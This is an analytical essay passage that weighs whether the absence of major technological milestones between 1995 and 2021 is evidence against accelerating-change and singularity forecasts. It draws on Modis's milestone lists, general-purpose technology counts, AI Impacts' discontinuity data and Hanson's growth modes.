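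The same correction rules out the ten-year doubling time. If the rate of canonical milestones had doubled every decade since 1900, two milestones before 1995 would imply about ten between 1995 and 2021. Even without the gap, successive intervals of 50 and 45 years are inconsistent with a rate that doubles every decade. Kurzweil was also counting smaller events. He wrote in 2001 that paradigm shifts took only a few years and gave the World Wide Web as his example. His doubling time can apply to canonical milestones only if they began to accelerate much faster around 1995, and the gap is modest evidence that they did not.

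### When one late milestone delays the rest

These calculations assume that the rate rises with time even when no breakthroughs arrive. That does not fit the usual explanation of acceleration, in which each breakthrough supplies tools for the next. In the model of Bellina and colleagues, each milestone adds to the stock of things that people can combine, which multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. The rate stays constant between milestones.

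On this assumption, a gap is much weaker evidence against a steep trend. After 1995, Modis's exponential implies one milestone per 13.4 years until the next one arrives. The chance that none arrives in 26 years is then 14 percent instead of 0.7 percent, and the odds in favour of a steady rate drop from 86:1 to 4:1. For Korotayev's hyperbola, with one milestone per 16.6 years, the chance is 21 percent and the odds are below 3:1. A late milestone also postpones the limit, because the limit is always a fixed multiple of the current interval after the latest milestone. The limit still exists, though, and the next few milestones should follow the late one quickly.

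The likelihood ratio of 86 is therefore too high, but a ratio of 3 or 4 is probably too low. The lower figure assumes that waiting times vary as much as those between random events, and Modis's intervals have been more regular. Of the 26 earlier intervals, the one that most exceeded the length predicted by Korotayev's curve lasted 1.54 times that length. By 2021 the current interval, still unfinished, had reached 1.57 times its predicted length. If intervals keep varying around the curve as much as they have, a delay this long has about a 1 in 27 chance, while a wait of 26 years would be normal under a steady rate. The likelihood ratio is then roughly 25, though this may be too high because a curve usually fits the data used to draw it better than it fits new data.

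*The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) likewise describes a related law in biology, under which the intervals between major evolutionary leaps shrink only on average and the actual dates scatter around the predicted ones. The predicted dates are peaks of probability, so a single peak without a leap does not refute the law. The book also reports the opposite pattern, deceleration, in echinoderms (the group that includes starfish and sea urchins) and in the first stages of rodent evolution. Shrinking intervals are therefore not a general rule of evolution that a forecaster could rely on when the recent data are unclear.

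### Clusters and empty stretches

If breakthroughs come in clusters, long gaps are more common than they would be under a Poisson process. The idea that major innovations arrive in waves goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, or at least his followers. Silverberg says Schumpeter never claimed that unrelated breakthroughs cluster.

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen tested several precise versions of the claim that basic innovations cluster, using a combined list of innovations. The data supported only the weakest version, that yearly counts vary more than they would in a Poisson process. In Silverberg's summary, the clusters are real but purely random. They do not recur at regular intervals, and one cluster does not set off another. De Groot and Franses (2005) disagree. In *Cycles in basic innovations*, they fitted cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years to annual counts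 from 1764 to 1976. If they are right, a gap might be the low point of a cycle. But their series covers only three and a half repetitions of the 61-year cycle, and a model with five cycles can fit a good deal of random variation.

If milestones cluster at random, a long gap would be weaker evidence against fast growth. Silverberg and Verspagen preferred a negative binomial model, which lets the underlying rate vary at random. In a strongly clustered version, the chance of no events is 1/(1 + m) instead of e^(−m), where m is the expected number of events. The chance of an empty 26 years is then 65 percent at a steady rate, 25 percent with three expected milestones and 17 percent with five. The odds against Korotayev's hyperbola, with the rate added up, fall from 11 to 2.6, and those against Modis's exponential fall from 86 to 3.9. The comparison with slow exponential growth hardly changes,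 because the gap provided almost no evidence there to begin with.

This objection applies only partly to canonical milestones. Each one is a cluster of events, so DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy together count as one milestone. This definition already accounts for much of the clustering, which helps explain why the intervals are so regular. A critic who counts individual inventions instead has to allow for clusters, but also has many more events, so a 26-year period without any is unlikely.

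### When to start and stop counting

By 2012, when Modis first argued from missing milestones, the odds against his exponential were only about two to one. The odds against Korotayev's hyperbola were no higher if we generate its dates in sequence. The gap could not yet support a conclusion about any pattern in the table. Almost all the evidence against the hyperbolas comes from the following decade, when their predicted rates rose steeply.

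The odds also depend on the starting point. If Modis had kept to his original count from 2000, with two missing milestones instead of five, the odds would be about 5 to 1 instead of 86 to 1.

Stopping the count at a particular date does not in itself distort a likelihood ratio, as long as the calculation uses everything known by then. The result is still provisional, since the gap has not ended. If a milestone arrives, the ratio changes abruptly, because the growth patterns that made the gap improbable also gave the highest probability to an arrival at that moment.

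Suppose a milestone had come in 2022, a year after the count ended. To compare two patterns, we multiply each pattern's chance of no milestone up to that year by its rate in that year. The steady rate is still one per 47.5 years, while a doubling every ten years gives one per 7 years. The odds of 2.7 to one against the ten-year doubling would become about 2.2 to one in its favour. For Korotayev's hyperbola, with the rate added up, the odds of 11 to one against it would shrink to almost even, because by 2022 that curve implies a milestone every three and a half years.

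If the rate of Modis's exponential depends on the calendar, the trend would not recover in this way, because its limit has passed. If the rate depends on the milestones, a new milestone would revive the trend and its precise prediction that the next will follow about six years later. A second long wait would then be much stronger evidence against the trend than the first.

The argument from a gap is also subject to a selection effect. People tend to make it when a gap is already long, rather than just after a milestone, so readers see it more often than its record of success would justify. To avoid this, researchers can choose the date of the count and define a milestone in advance. Unlike most participants in this debate, Modis published predicted dates in advance, but he did not specify how late a milestone could be before he would reject a curve.

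### A singularity that starts with self-improving machines

Some forecasts expect a singularity to begin when machines improve themselves, rather than extrapolating it from a historical trend. Suppose two forecasters expect ordinary research to produce one milestone per 47.5 years, but one also expects self-improving machines to arrive in 2040 and greatly accelerate progress. Their forecasts are identical before 2040. Both give a 58 percent chance of no milestone from 1995 to 2021, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the gap doesn't favor either forecast.

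The result would be the same if both expected milestones to become rarer before 2040. The steps towards self-improving machines may all be small advances. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) builds a growth model in which AI self-improvement drives output to infinity at a finite date. It also argues that such a curve can describe growth accurately for a limited period even if it fails over the whole of history. One formula does not have to cover the years both before and after machines can improve themselves.

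If a gap in the trend is not evidence against an intelligence explosion, then the trend was not evidence for it either. Fifteen billion years of shrinking intervals also have a likelihood ratio of 1 if both forecasters explain them in the same way. Someone who defends the intelligence explosion by calling the years after 1995 irrelevant therefore cannot count the printing press, the steam engine and the transistor as support for it.

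Kurzweil cannot avoid the gap in this way, because his case depends on the trend. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of such predictions, contrasts him with Vinge on this point. It argues that his cascade of S-curves lets him deflect doubts about any particular technology and present superhuman intelligence as inevitable. His forecast becomes less certain when the cascade appears to pause.

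Good's argument rests on the feedback loop instead. Critics have to ask whether machines can take over research and whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and they can't answer either question from a list of past milestones. Defenders can therefore give up the historical trend and keep the hypothesis, but they then have to support the hypothesis entirely with evidence about machines.

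A forecaster can take a position between these two by using the trend only to predict when the explosion will begin. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. If we spread his expectation evenly over those 25 years, there was a 64 percent chance that it would arrive by 2021. Its absence by then favoured a later date, or none at all, over Vinge's range by 2.8 to one. This counts against his dates but not against the mechanism. The gap would not count against someone who had always expected the explosion between 2030 and 2055, because it could not test that prediction.

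## How common long gaps have been

The chances in the previous section depend on a starting rate of one milestone per 47.5 years, which comes from Modis's list alone. We can also judge the 26-year gap by how often gaps that long have occurred before. That depends on who drew up the list and how strict their criteria were. Gaps last about a century if the list includes only steam, electricity and computing, but there are hardly any long gaps if it includes every invention that founded an industry.

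### Modis's own intervals

On the list of milestones that Modis used in 2022, the last four completed intervals are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. The list goes back to the Big Bang and has no interval shorter than 45 years, so 26 years was not a long wait by past standards. Of the 534 years between his dates for the printing press (1461) and the internet (1995), 430, or 81 percent, came at least 26 years after the latest milestone. Between 1900 and 1995 the share is still 45 percent. A milestone could have seemed overdue in 1810, 1930 or 1980, but each of those intervals turned out shorter than the previous one.

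This comparison favors acceleration too much, because if intervals keep shrinking, almost any new one will look short beside the old ones. It is fairer to compare each interval with the one before it. By 2021 the gap had reached 58 percent of the previous interval. In 9 of the 26 earlier steps on the list, the interval shrank no more than that, so one slow step is ordinary. But the step before it was also slow, from 50 years to 45. Over the two steps together, the interval had fallen only to 52 percent of its earlier length. Only one of the 25 earlier pairs of steps showed so little shrinkage, between the domestication of fire and the first rock art. Two slow steps in a row are therefore unusual, and the first of them depends on the 45-year interval, for which Modis is the only source.

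Modis's revised list of 14 milestones, published in 2025, starts with fire and ends with AI, which he dates to 2023. Its last five intervals are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. If we accept AI as a milestone, the gap that ended in 2023 is the shortest interval on either list.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads across most of the economy, has many uses and makes further inventions possible. In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 such technologies in all of history.

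| Period | Number | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 AD | 7 | domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to 1500 | 2 | water wheel, three-masted ship |
| 16th century | 1 | printing |
| 17th century | 0 | |
| 18th century | 2 | steam engine, factory system |
| 19th century | 4 | railways, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
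| 20th century | 7 | car, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology |
| 21st century | 1 | nanotechnology |

The book dates most of these only to a century or part of one, so the gaps are approximate. The longest since 1800 is roughly 60 years, from the steam engine and factory system of the late eighteenth century to the railways and iron steamships of the mid-nineteenth. A later gap of about 30 years runs from mass production (Ford's moving assembly line started in 1913) to the first electronic computers in the mid-1940s. This gap is longer if it ends when the computer matured. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey write in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that the computer was clearly not yet a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly was one by 1990.

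If major technologies arrive at the twentieth century's rate of seven per hundred years, a random 26-year period has a 16 percent chance of containing none. At the nineteenth century's rate of four, the chance is 35 percent. The rise from four to seven is weak evidence of acceleration, because if eleven technologies fell at random across two centuries, the later century would get at least seven of them 27 percent of the time.

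The length of the gap after 1995 on this list depends on whether nanotechnology counts. The book included it in 2005, when the entry was closer to a forecast than a historical record. Without it, nothing on the list arrived between the internet and AI, and the gap is about as long as Modis's.

Other economists use a much stricter definition. Bekar and his co-authors quote a description of the field as split between scholars who accept only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution (steam, electricity and, more doubtfully, information and communication technology) and scholars who accept many more. The two groups agree on the history but define the term differently. If only the two or three count, they arrive about a century apart, and the chance of going 26 years without a new one rises from 16 to 77 percent.

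In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) doubted that the longer list applied a consistent standard. He asked why the wheel and the engine qualify but the pulley, the lever and the ball-bearing do not. He also objected that a printing press only reproduces information, whereas electricity is used to make countless other goods. Bekar and colleagues reply that every useful category has borderline cases, such as economists' division of industries into capital-intensive and labour-intensive. That is a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't help with measuring gaps, because the list has only 24 entries in about ten thousand years and a handful of borderline cases can create or close a gap.

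Mokyr also notes in his review that, by the book's own account, steam power played a relatively minor part in the Industrial Revolution. If the greatest acceleration in economic history owed little to the general-purpose technology of its day, growth need not slow when no new one appears.

### Basic innovations and the clustering debate

In the debate about long economic waves, a basic innovation is the first commercial use of an invention that founds a new industry or transforms an old one, such as photography, the telephone or nylon. This standard is less strict than Modis's. In the 1970s the German economist Gerhard Mensch argued that basic innovations come in bursts during depressions, and he found peaks around 1825, 1886 and 1935. He thought firms keep improving their existing products while these sell, and risk something radically new only when the old markets stagnate. The economist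 Alfred Kleinknecht later combined several compilers' lists of innovations and also argued that innovations cluster.

If Mensch was right, a long run of small advances normally comes before a burst and doesn't mean that growth has ended. His three peaks are 61 and 49 years apart. At the average spacing, the next ones would fall around 1990 and 2045, with a low point shortly before 2020. The internet and the lack of breakthroughs after it fit this pattern quite well, but AI fits badly because it arrived close to the low point. Two intervals are too few for either the match or the mismatch to be strong evidence.

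Silverberg and Verspagen used Poisson regression in *Breaking the waves* to test whether the bunching is more than luck, and found only random clusters. They first let the expected number of innovations per year change smoothly over time, so that a rising trend wouldn't be mistaken for a cluster. They then checked whether the actual counts varied around the trend more than independent random events would.

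Random clustering makes long gaps much more common only if slow periods last for years. A list with 80 entries over the 213 years from 1764 to 1976, the period that de Groot and Franses studied, has an average interval of 2.7 years. If the entries arrive independently, the chance that a given 26-year period has none is about 1 in 17,000. If the underlying rate varies strongly but changes at random every year, good and bad years mostly cancel out, and the chance is still only 1 in 4,000. It reaches 9 percent if a single rate, high or low, persists for the whole 26 years. The previous section's allowance for clustering assumed this persistence, which extra scatter in yearly counts does not establish, so that allowance favored the defenders of fast growth.

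These series are also the best evidence that the rate of major innovation has risen at all. Silverberg reports an increase of 0.5 to 1 percent a year, which amounts to a three- to sevenfold rise over two centuries. The counts stop in 1976, two decades before the gap began, so nobody can use them to check whether the rise continued.

### Sudden jumps in technological trends

All the lists so far depend on somebody's judgement of what was important. The research group AI Impacts instead looked for sudden jumps in measurable quantities, to learn whether AI might advance abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production and the power of explosives.

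The group measured each jump in years of normal progress. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention raises it to 800 today, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. The group counted a jump of 100 years or more as large, and a large jump as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it.

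*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 14 large, robust jumps, which came from ten events. The earliest was the Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC. The next were the giant steamship *Great Eastern* and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, both from 1858, and a second cable in 1866. The others were the Paris Gun (1918), the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), the George Washington Bridge (1931), nuclear weapons (1945), the intercontinental ballistic missile (1957) and a high-temperature superconductor (1987).

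Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.001 per trend per year, or about one every thousand years in a single trend. At that rate, 38 trends together would produce one about every 26 years. The group picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound of how often jumps occur. The gaps would probably be longer in an ordinary set of trends.

Even this favourable sample has long gaps. No large, robust jump came in the 52 years between the second telegraph cable and the Paris Gun, in the 30 years between the missile and the superconductor, or in the 33 years from the superconductor to Grace's article. From 1900 to 2020 there were six events, an average of one every 20 years, and in 29 of those 120 years, at least 26 years had passed since the latest event.

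Grace saw no obvious increase in the rate of jumps since 1800. If we include jumps of 10 to 100 years, seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960. If jumps came at a steady rate, seven or more of the nine would fall in the first half of the period about 9 percent of the time, so this is a mild hint of a slowdown. Part of the apparent slowdown may come from the data, because several series end early. The flight speed series stops in 1976 and the superconductor series in 1993.

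These jumps are different from milestones, however. Of the ten events, only nuclear weapons are also on Modis's list. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Penicillin caused no jump in any trend the group examined. Printing did not cause a robust jump either, although the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly afterwards. Because a breakthrough can change the pace of progress without a visible jump, a shortage of jumps is only weak evidence that breakthroughs were rare.

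Two of the case histories show how long a trend can stall. Five successive Egyptian pyramids raised the record height for a structure to 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The second case is closer to Modis's argument because the trend was hyperbolic. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships followed a curve that would have become infinite in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, appeared a decade before that date, and Grace's impression is that nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Hyperbolic growth in ship size did end in a long gap, but shipbuilding did not decline for good and technology in general kept advancing.

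### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of total world output over two million years. A sum of four exponentials, each of which he calls a growth mode, matched the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004, had an error of 10 percent, although it had fewer adjustable constants.

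| Mode | Output doubles every | Began to dominate | Lasted | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | about 2 million years | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 6,400 years | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 173 years | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | not yet over | more than 6.3 by 2000 |

Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the 58-year mode, which seems only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He preferred a three-mode version in which the last change is gradual.

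On this view, growth within a mode is steady however many inventions arrive, and only a handful of the thousands of large changes in history altered the growth rate. DNA, the transistor and the internet all fall within the industrial mode and did not start a new one. At the industrial rate, output doubles less than twice in 26 years, and every earlier mode lasted for more doublings than that. The absence of Modis's milestones would therefore not be evidence of a slowdown, nor would their arrival have been evidence of acceleration.

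For Hanson, the relevant gap is the time since the last change of mode. If industry lasts for as many doublings as one of the three modes before it, the next mode arrives in 1963, 2032 or 2066, and the first date has passed without one. In his preferred version, the corresponding dates were 1976 and 1996, which had both passed when he revised the paper in 2000. He didn't take this as a refutation, and counting doublings differently moved the dates to 2067 and 2075. Such dates are imprecise. When he refitted the preferred model with data only up to 1900, the date at which industry becomes dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060.

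A quiet period is also weak evidence about how close the next mode is. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its previous value in one year and by 6 percent the next. Within six years of becoming noticeable, it multiplies output by more than all of earlier history did. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, still predicts a transition that takes no more than about five years, some time in the next century or so. Hanson suggests that the new mode might exist on a small scale well before then. Looking for small sectors that are growing unusually fast would be more useful than counting milestones.

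This assumes that the modes are real. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could also have produced slow early phases and a fast modern one. There have been only two or three transitions, and the data for the early ones are very poor, so we cannot tell from the history which explanation is right.

### What such short lists can support

The table gives the chance of 26 years with no entries if entries arrive at random at each list's recent average rate. Because a few entries give only a rough estimate of that rate, the last column repeats the calculation for the highest and lowest rates that fit the same count (a 95 percent confidence interval). The row for basic innovations uses the 80-entry example.

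| List | Typical interval | Longest recent gap | Chance of none in 26 years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, 28 milestones | 47.5 years | 50 years (1900–1950) | 58% | 14–94% |
| Modis, revised list with AI | 42 years | 55 years (1896–1951) | 54% | 17–88% |
| General-purpose technologies, long list | 14 years | about 30 years (1913 to mid-1940s) | 16% | 2–48% |
| General-purpose technologies, short list | about 100 years | about 100 years | 77% | 39–97% |
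| Basic innovations | under 3 years | unknown after 1976 | under 0.1%, or 9% with lasting slow spells | not calculated |
| AI Impacts, large robust jumps | 20 years | 33 years (1987–2020) | 27% | 6–62% |
| Hanson's growth modes | 173 years or more | over 120 years (since 1903) | normal | too few to calculate |

A gap of 26 years is unremarkable on every list whose standard for inclusion is about as high as Modis's or higher. It would be very surprising only on a list of basic innovations, and Modis never claimed that those had stopped.

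The short lists have too few entries to show whether the rate of breakthroughs is rising or falling. If the true rate doubled from one century to the next, a researcher would need about 55 entries across the two centuries to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Modis's list has four entries since 1800, counting AI, and the long list of general-purpose technologies has about a dozen.

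## Whether milestones can be counted and dated fairly

Each list has so few entries that wrongly adding, omitting or misdating one milestone can reverse the result. Some of these errors make the gap after 1995 look like stronger evidence against acceleration than it is, but correcting others would help Modis's case.

### Whether memory creates the trend

At the end of his 2012 chapter, Modis plays devil's advocate against his own data. He recalls a woman telling him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was just as important as the internet. He asks whether Thomas Edison would have agreed with her, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook or even the internet was. Fewer events stand out the further back anyone looks, so he wonders whether there has been any acceleration at all. He later wrote that the book's editor had objected vehemently to the passage.

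In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber lists turning points over 40,000 years, each about half as far from 2040 as the one before. He then asks whether the pattern comes from the way people remember. History books may give the period from two to four lifetimes ago as much space as the period from four to eight lifetimes ago, which is twice as long, and that would produce such a trend. He imagines a historian in 1525 who noticed that Columbus reached America 48 years after the printing press, and that the Reformation followed 24 years later. If the intervals kept halving, to 12, 6 and 3 years, history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber also warns readers about his own motives, since he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see what happens in 2040.

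Under this rule, a list contains one milestone for every doubling of age. If the latest is 10 years old, the earlier ones are 20, 40 and 80 years old. The intervals therefore halve towards the present even if breakthroughs have always come at a steady rate. The Weber–Fechner law in psychology describes a similar effect, in which people notice proportional differences, so the step from 10 to 20 years ago feels as large as the step from 1,000 to 2,000.

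Kevin Drum found a related problem in Kurzweil's best-known chart, which plots the time between major events against how long ago they happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Drum pointed out that the line stopped about 30 years before the present. When he extended it to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, because its time axis counts backwards from the present and cannot include the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. If he is right, the lack of weekly inventions doesn't contradict the chart, but the chart doesn't support a forecast of a singularity either.

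The writer Kevin Kelly went further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that such a chart points to the present whenever someone draws it, so Benjamin Franklin would have concluded in 1800 that the singularity was happening then. Kurzweil (2006) answered in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see, not to a point of infinity. That clarifies the metaphor but doesn't settle whether the trend is an illusion.

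Modis's list allows a partial check of Kelly's claim. If each interval between milestones is half the previous one, the limit comes as long after the latest milestone as that milestone came after the one before it. The table applies this rule to the list as it would have stood after each milestone.

| Latest milestone | Interval before it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Printing press, 1461 | 901 years | 2362 |
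| Steam engine, 1777 | 316 years | 2093 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | 123 years | 2023 |
| DNA and nuclear energy, 1950 | 50 years | 2000 |
| Internet, 1995 | 45 years | 2040 |

Using the milestones up to the steam engine, Franklin would have expected the limit in 2093, almost three centuries away. Kelly is right about ordinary exponential growth, in which no date is special, but the intervals on this list shrink towards a particular date. Franklin would have gone wrong only if he had used a different list, full of eighteenth-century events that people have since forgotten. Kelly's claim therefore depends on Schmidhuber's idea about memory. Researchers would need lists from centuries ago to test it, but Schmidhuber notes that the historians Kurzweil used are all present-day.

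Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, accepts that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but concludes that the lists of Modis and Panov mainly reflect real acceleration. In his earlier paper, he stressed that the two men shared no sources, and 27 of the 30 references behind Panov's list were in Russian. Both lists have a milestone in 1950, but Modis's is DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and Panov's is the shift of most workers in industrial countries to information and services.

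Independent sources protect against one compiler's preferences, but not against a bias that all compilers share. Modis and Panov both looked back from around the year 2000 and relied on writers who drew on memory. World population is better evidence because nobody selects it from memory. Between the years 1 and 1958, it followed a hyperbola with almost the same exponent as the two milestone lists (0.99, against 1.003 for Modis and 1.01 for Panov). Korotayev says this strengthened his belief in the pattern, although he has "lots of complaints" about how both men chose and dated their milestones. The population data are good evidence that something about human history accelerated until about 1970, but weaker evidence about milestones, because Bellina and colleagues concluded that different processes produce the two curves.

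If memory alone created the trend, the limit should fall in the year the compiler drew up the list, because a milestone from that year has an age of zero. Korotayev's fits put the limit at 2029 and 2027, more than twenty years after the lists. This is only slight evidence against a pure memory effect, because the limit would shift by a similar amount if the compiler remembered the last few decades about equally well.

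If memory created the whole trend, the gap is not evidence about whether technology is accelerating, because there was no real trend for it to break. If memory only exaggerated a real trend, fewer milestones were due after 1995 than the fitted curves imply, so the gap is less surprising.

Modis replied in 2025 that a handful of milestones of the highest importance should survive the passage of time. His forecasts also depend mostly on the six milestones from the Renaissance onward, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten a major one. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that old milestones have been forgotten, but it doesn't address the worry that the importance of recent ones is overstated. Later historians may treat the internet as a continuation of the computer, in which case the gap began in 1950 and had lasted 71 years by 2021, much longer than the 50-year gap before it.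 Correcting this recency bias would strengthen the case for a slowdown.

### Old lists and new milestones

Recency bias should also have helped to fill the gap. The latest milestone on Modis's list was five years old in 2000, so a list with the same bias in 2021 would probably have had a milestone around 2016. But nobody drew up new lists in 2021. For the years up to 1995, Modis counted entries in lists that existed by 2002, and for the years after, he relied on his own judgement that there was no obvious candidate.

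Lists written before a period can't include its milestones, so the period looks empty. Without Modis's own list, the same method would have shown in 2000 a gap of at least a century, even though nuclear energy and the transistor were developed during that time. His list filled that gap, but he made no similar correction for the years after 1995 until he added AI.

Modis's revised study only partly solves this problem. Three of its four main lists come from the 2002 study. The fourth is a set of 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. The paper names two laureates and two other scientists who made suggestions. All four saw his existing list, and each suggested only one or two additions. People who are shown a list are likely to stay closer to it than they would if they wrote their own from scratch.

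### How long recognition takes

Because people take time to agree that an invention was a milestone, recent years look emptier than they were. In 1948 *The New York Times* reported the invention of the transistor at the end of its radio column, on page 46. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on the laser, recalled that the patent department at Bell Labs at first refused to patent it because light waves had never mattered to the telephone business. By the early 1990s, telephone companies were installing fibre-optic cables that used laser light to carry nearly 1.5 million conversations.

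Nobel prizes offer a rough measure of this lag. Schwichtenberg, in *Is scientific progress slowing down*, calculated that the average delay between the work and the prize was about 14 years until 1990 and has been 26 years since. Physics Today's *The Nobel Prize delay* found that the delay is growing faster than linearly in physics, chemistry and medicine. According to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, it averaged 30 years in chemistry over the past decade. If milestones took 26 years to recognise, a typical one from 1995 would have been recognised only in 2021, and most later ones would not have been recognised yet.

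The lag for milestones is probably shorter than that. Nobel committees reward discoveries, not their effects on society, and Scientific American notes that each award can go to at most three living people, so worthy candidates may have to wait. The delay can also be short when a discovery is obviously important. The Daily Free Press contrasts the 2025 physics prize, for work done in 1984, with the 2020 prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, awarded eight years after its development.

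The growing delay may itself be a sign of a slowdown. Schwichtenberg argues that if committees still took about 15 years, they should already have awarded plenty of prizes for work from the 2000s. Their preference for older work could mean that they have become slower, or that they have found less recent work worth rewarding. The Nobel figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

Modis thinks it unlikely that anyone has overlooked a milestone from recent decades. As he did in 2012, he points out that people quickly recognized the importance of the internet and nuclear energy. His argument is stronger than the story of the transistor suggests, because each canonical milestone is a cluster of developments, and only one of them has to be obvious. The atomic bomb would have drawn attention to the 1950 cluster even if everybody had ignored the transistor.

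He also dates each milestone to when society began to feel its impact, so the dates already include part of the lag. For example, he places the internet's milestone in 1995, although the first link of the network that became the internet dates from 1969. But he does not apply this rule consistently, because he includes the structure of DNA, discovered in 1953, in a milestone around 1950, although it had little effect on ordinary life for decades. If he also dated CRISPR by its discovery, it would fall inside the gap, but if he waited for its impact, it might count towards a milestone in the 2030s.

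Even a moderate lag in recognising milestones greatly weakens the argument. Suppose general agreement on a milestone comes nine years after society first feels its impact. A count made in 2021 then covers only the years to 2012. By the earlier calculations, the odds in favour of a steady rate over Modis's exponential drop from 86:1 to 1.9:1, and those over Korotayev's hyperbola, with the rate added up, drop from 11:1 to 2.9:1.

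### Bundles and averages

In the revised list, the milestone around 1900 combines 19 of the 128 events, including electricity, radio, the telephone, television, the car, the aeroplane, Einstein's physics and the First World War. The telephone dates from 1876 and television from the 1920s, so the milestone covers about half a century, roughly twice the length of the gap. Modis dates it to 1896, the average of its events' dates, which is 18 years before the First World War began. An error of that size matters because the exponential and logistic forecasts for the milestone after the internet are only 24 years apart.

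Grouping events can also create a trend. The revised study sorts events into bins that widen geometrically into the past. Suppose one notable event had happened every year. Bins covering 10 to 20 years ago, 20 to 40, 40 to 80 and 80 to 160 would have average ages of 15, 30, 60 and 120 years. The gaps between those averages, from oldest to most recent, are 60, 30 and 15 years, so they halve towards the present even though the events are evenly spaced.

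This cannot fully explain Modis's trend. If events had occurred at a steady rate, the older bins would hold far more entries than the recent ones, and in his sources they don't. His events become denser towards the present, whether because change really accelerated or because people remember recent events better. But the regular shortening of the intervals comes partly from how he grouped the events.

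The two versions of his list show how much depends on such choices. The 2002 version dates *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago. The 2025 version puts fire first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* roughly 300,000 years ago. It also merges agriculture and the first cities, which were separate milestones about 8,000 years apart in the earlier version. These changes hardly affect his forecasts, which depend on the last few centuries, but another compiler could make similar changes to recent milestones, such as merging the internet with the transistor.

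### Whether milestones are equally important

Modis accepts that the 128 events differ in importance, but he treats the 14 clusters as equal because they are the most important. The largest items of a kind are not always nearly equal. The 14 highest mountains differ in height by only about 10 percent, but some of the largest fortunes are many times larger than others. Nobody has shown that the most important breakthroughs are nearly equal in importance.

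His formula cannot settle this because it assumes that all milestones are equally important. If one was actually half as important as the others, its calculated change would be twice the change it brought.

Unequal importance could also make the intervals between milestones shrink without any acceleration. Suppose breakthroughs half as important are twice as common, and compilers halve the importance they require with each successive milestone because recent events look more important to them. The intervals would then halve while the true rate of breakthroughs stayed constant. If a compiler later returned to the old standard, a gap would appear. Modis may have done something like this when he accepted the internet as a milestone in 2000 and then found nothing comparable for two decades.

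### Candidates from the years without a milestone

Several developments between 1995 and 2021 might qualify. The iPhone came out in 2007 and started the mass adoption of smartphones. CRISPR made gene editing much easier from 2012 onward. The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2009 and 2019. In December 2020, regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines, against Covid-19.

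Modis judged the inventions of the period around 1900 together, so a fair comparison has to judge the recent candidates together too. A sceptic who takes them one at a time can call each a small advance. The smartphone combined a telephone, a computer and the internet. Engineers had been making solar cells since the 1950s, doctors had been vaccinating people since the eighteenth century, and biologists could already edit genes, though with more difficulty. Someone in 1900 could likewise have dismissed the car as a carriage with an engine and electric light as a replacement for gas.

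Judged by its effects up to 2021, the recent bundle probably does not meet the standard of "radio, electricity, automobile, airplane". Electricity and the car changed where people lived, how factories worked and how armies fought, and no recent candidate except the smartphone has altered daily life for most of the world. However, the older bundle had a century to show its effects before Modis assessed it. In 1930, only about one American farm in ten had electricity, and very few people had ever travelled by air. A compiler who assessed each bundle a decade or two after its average date would find them much closer.

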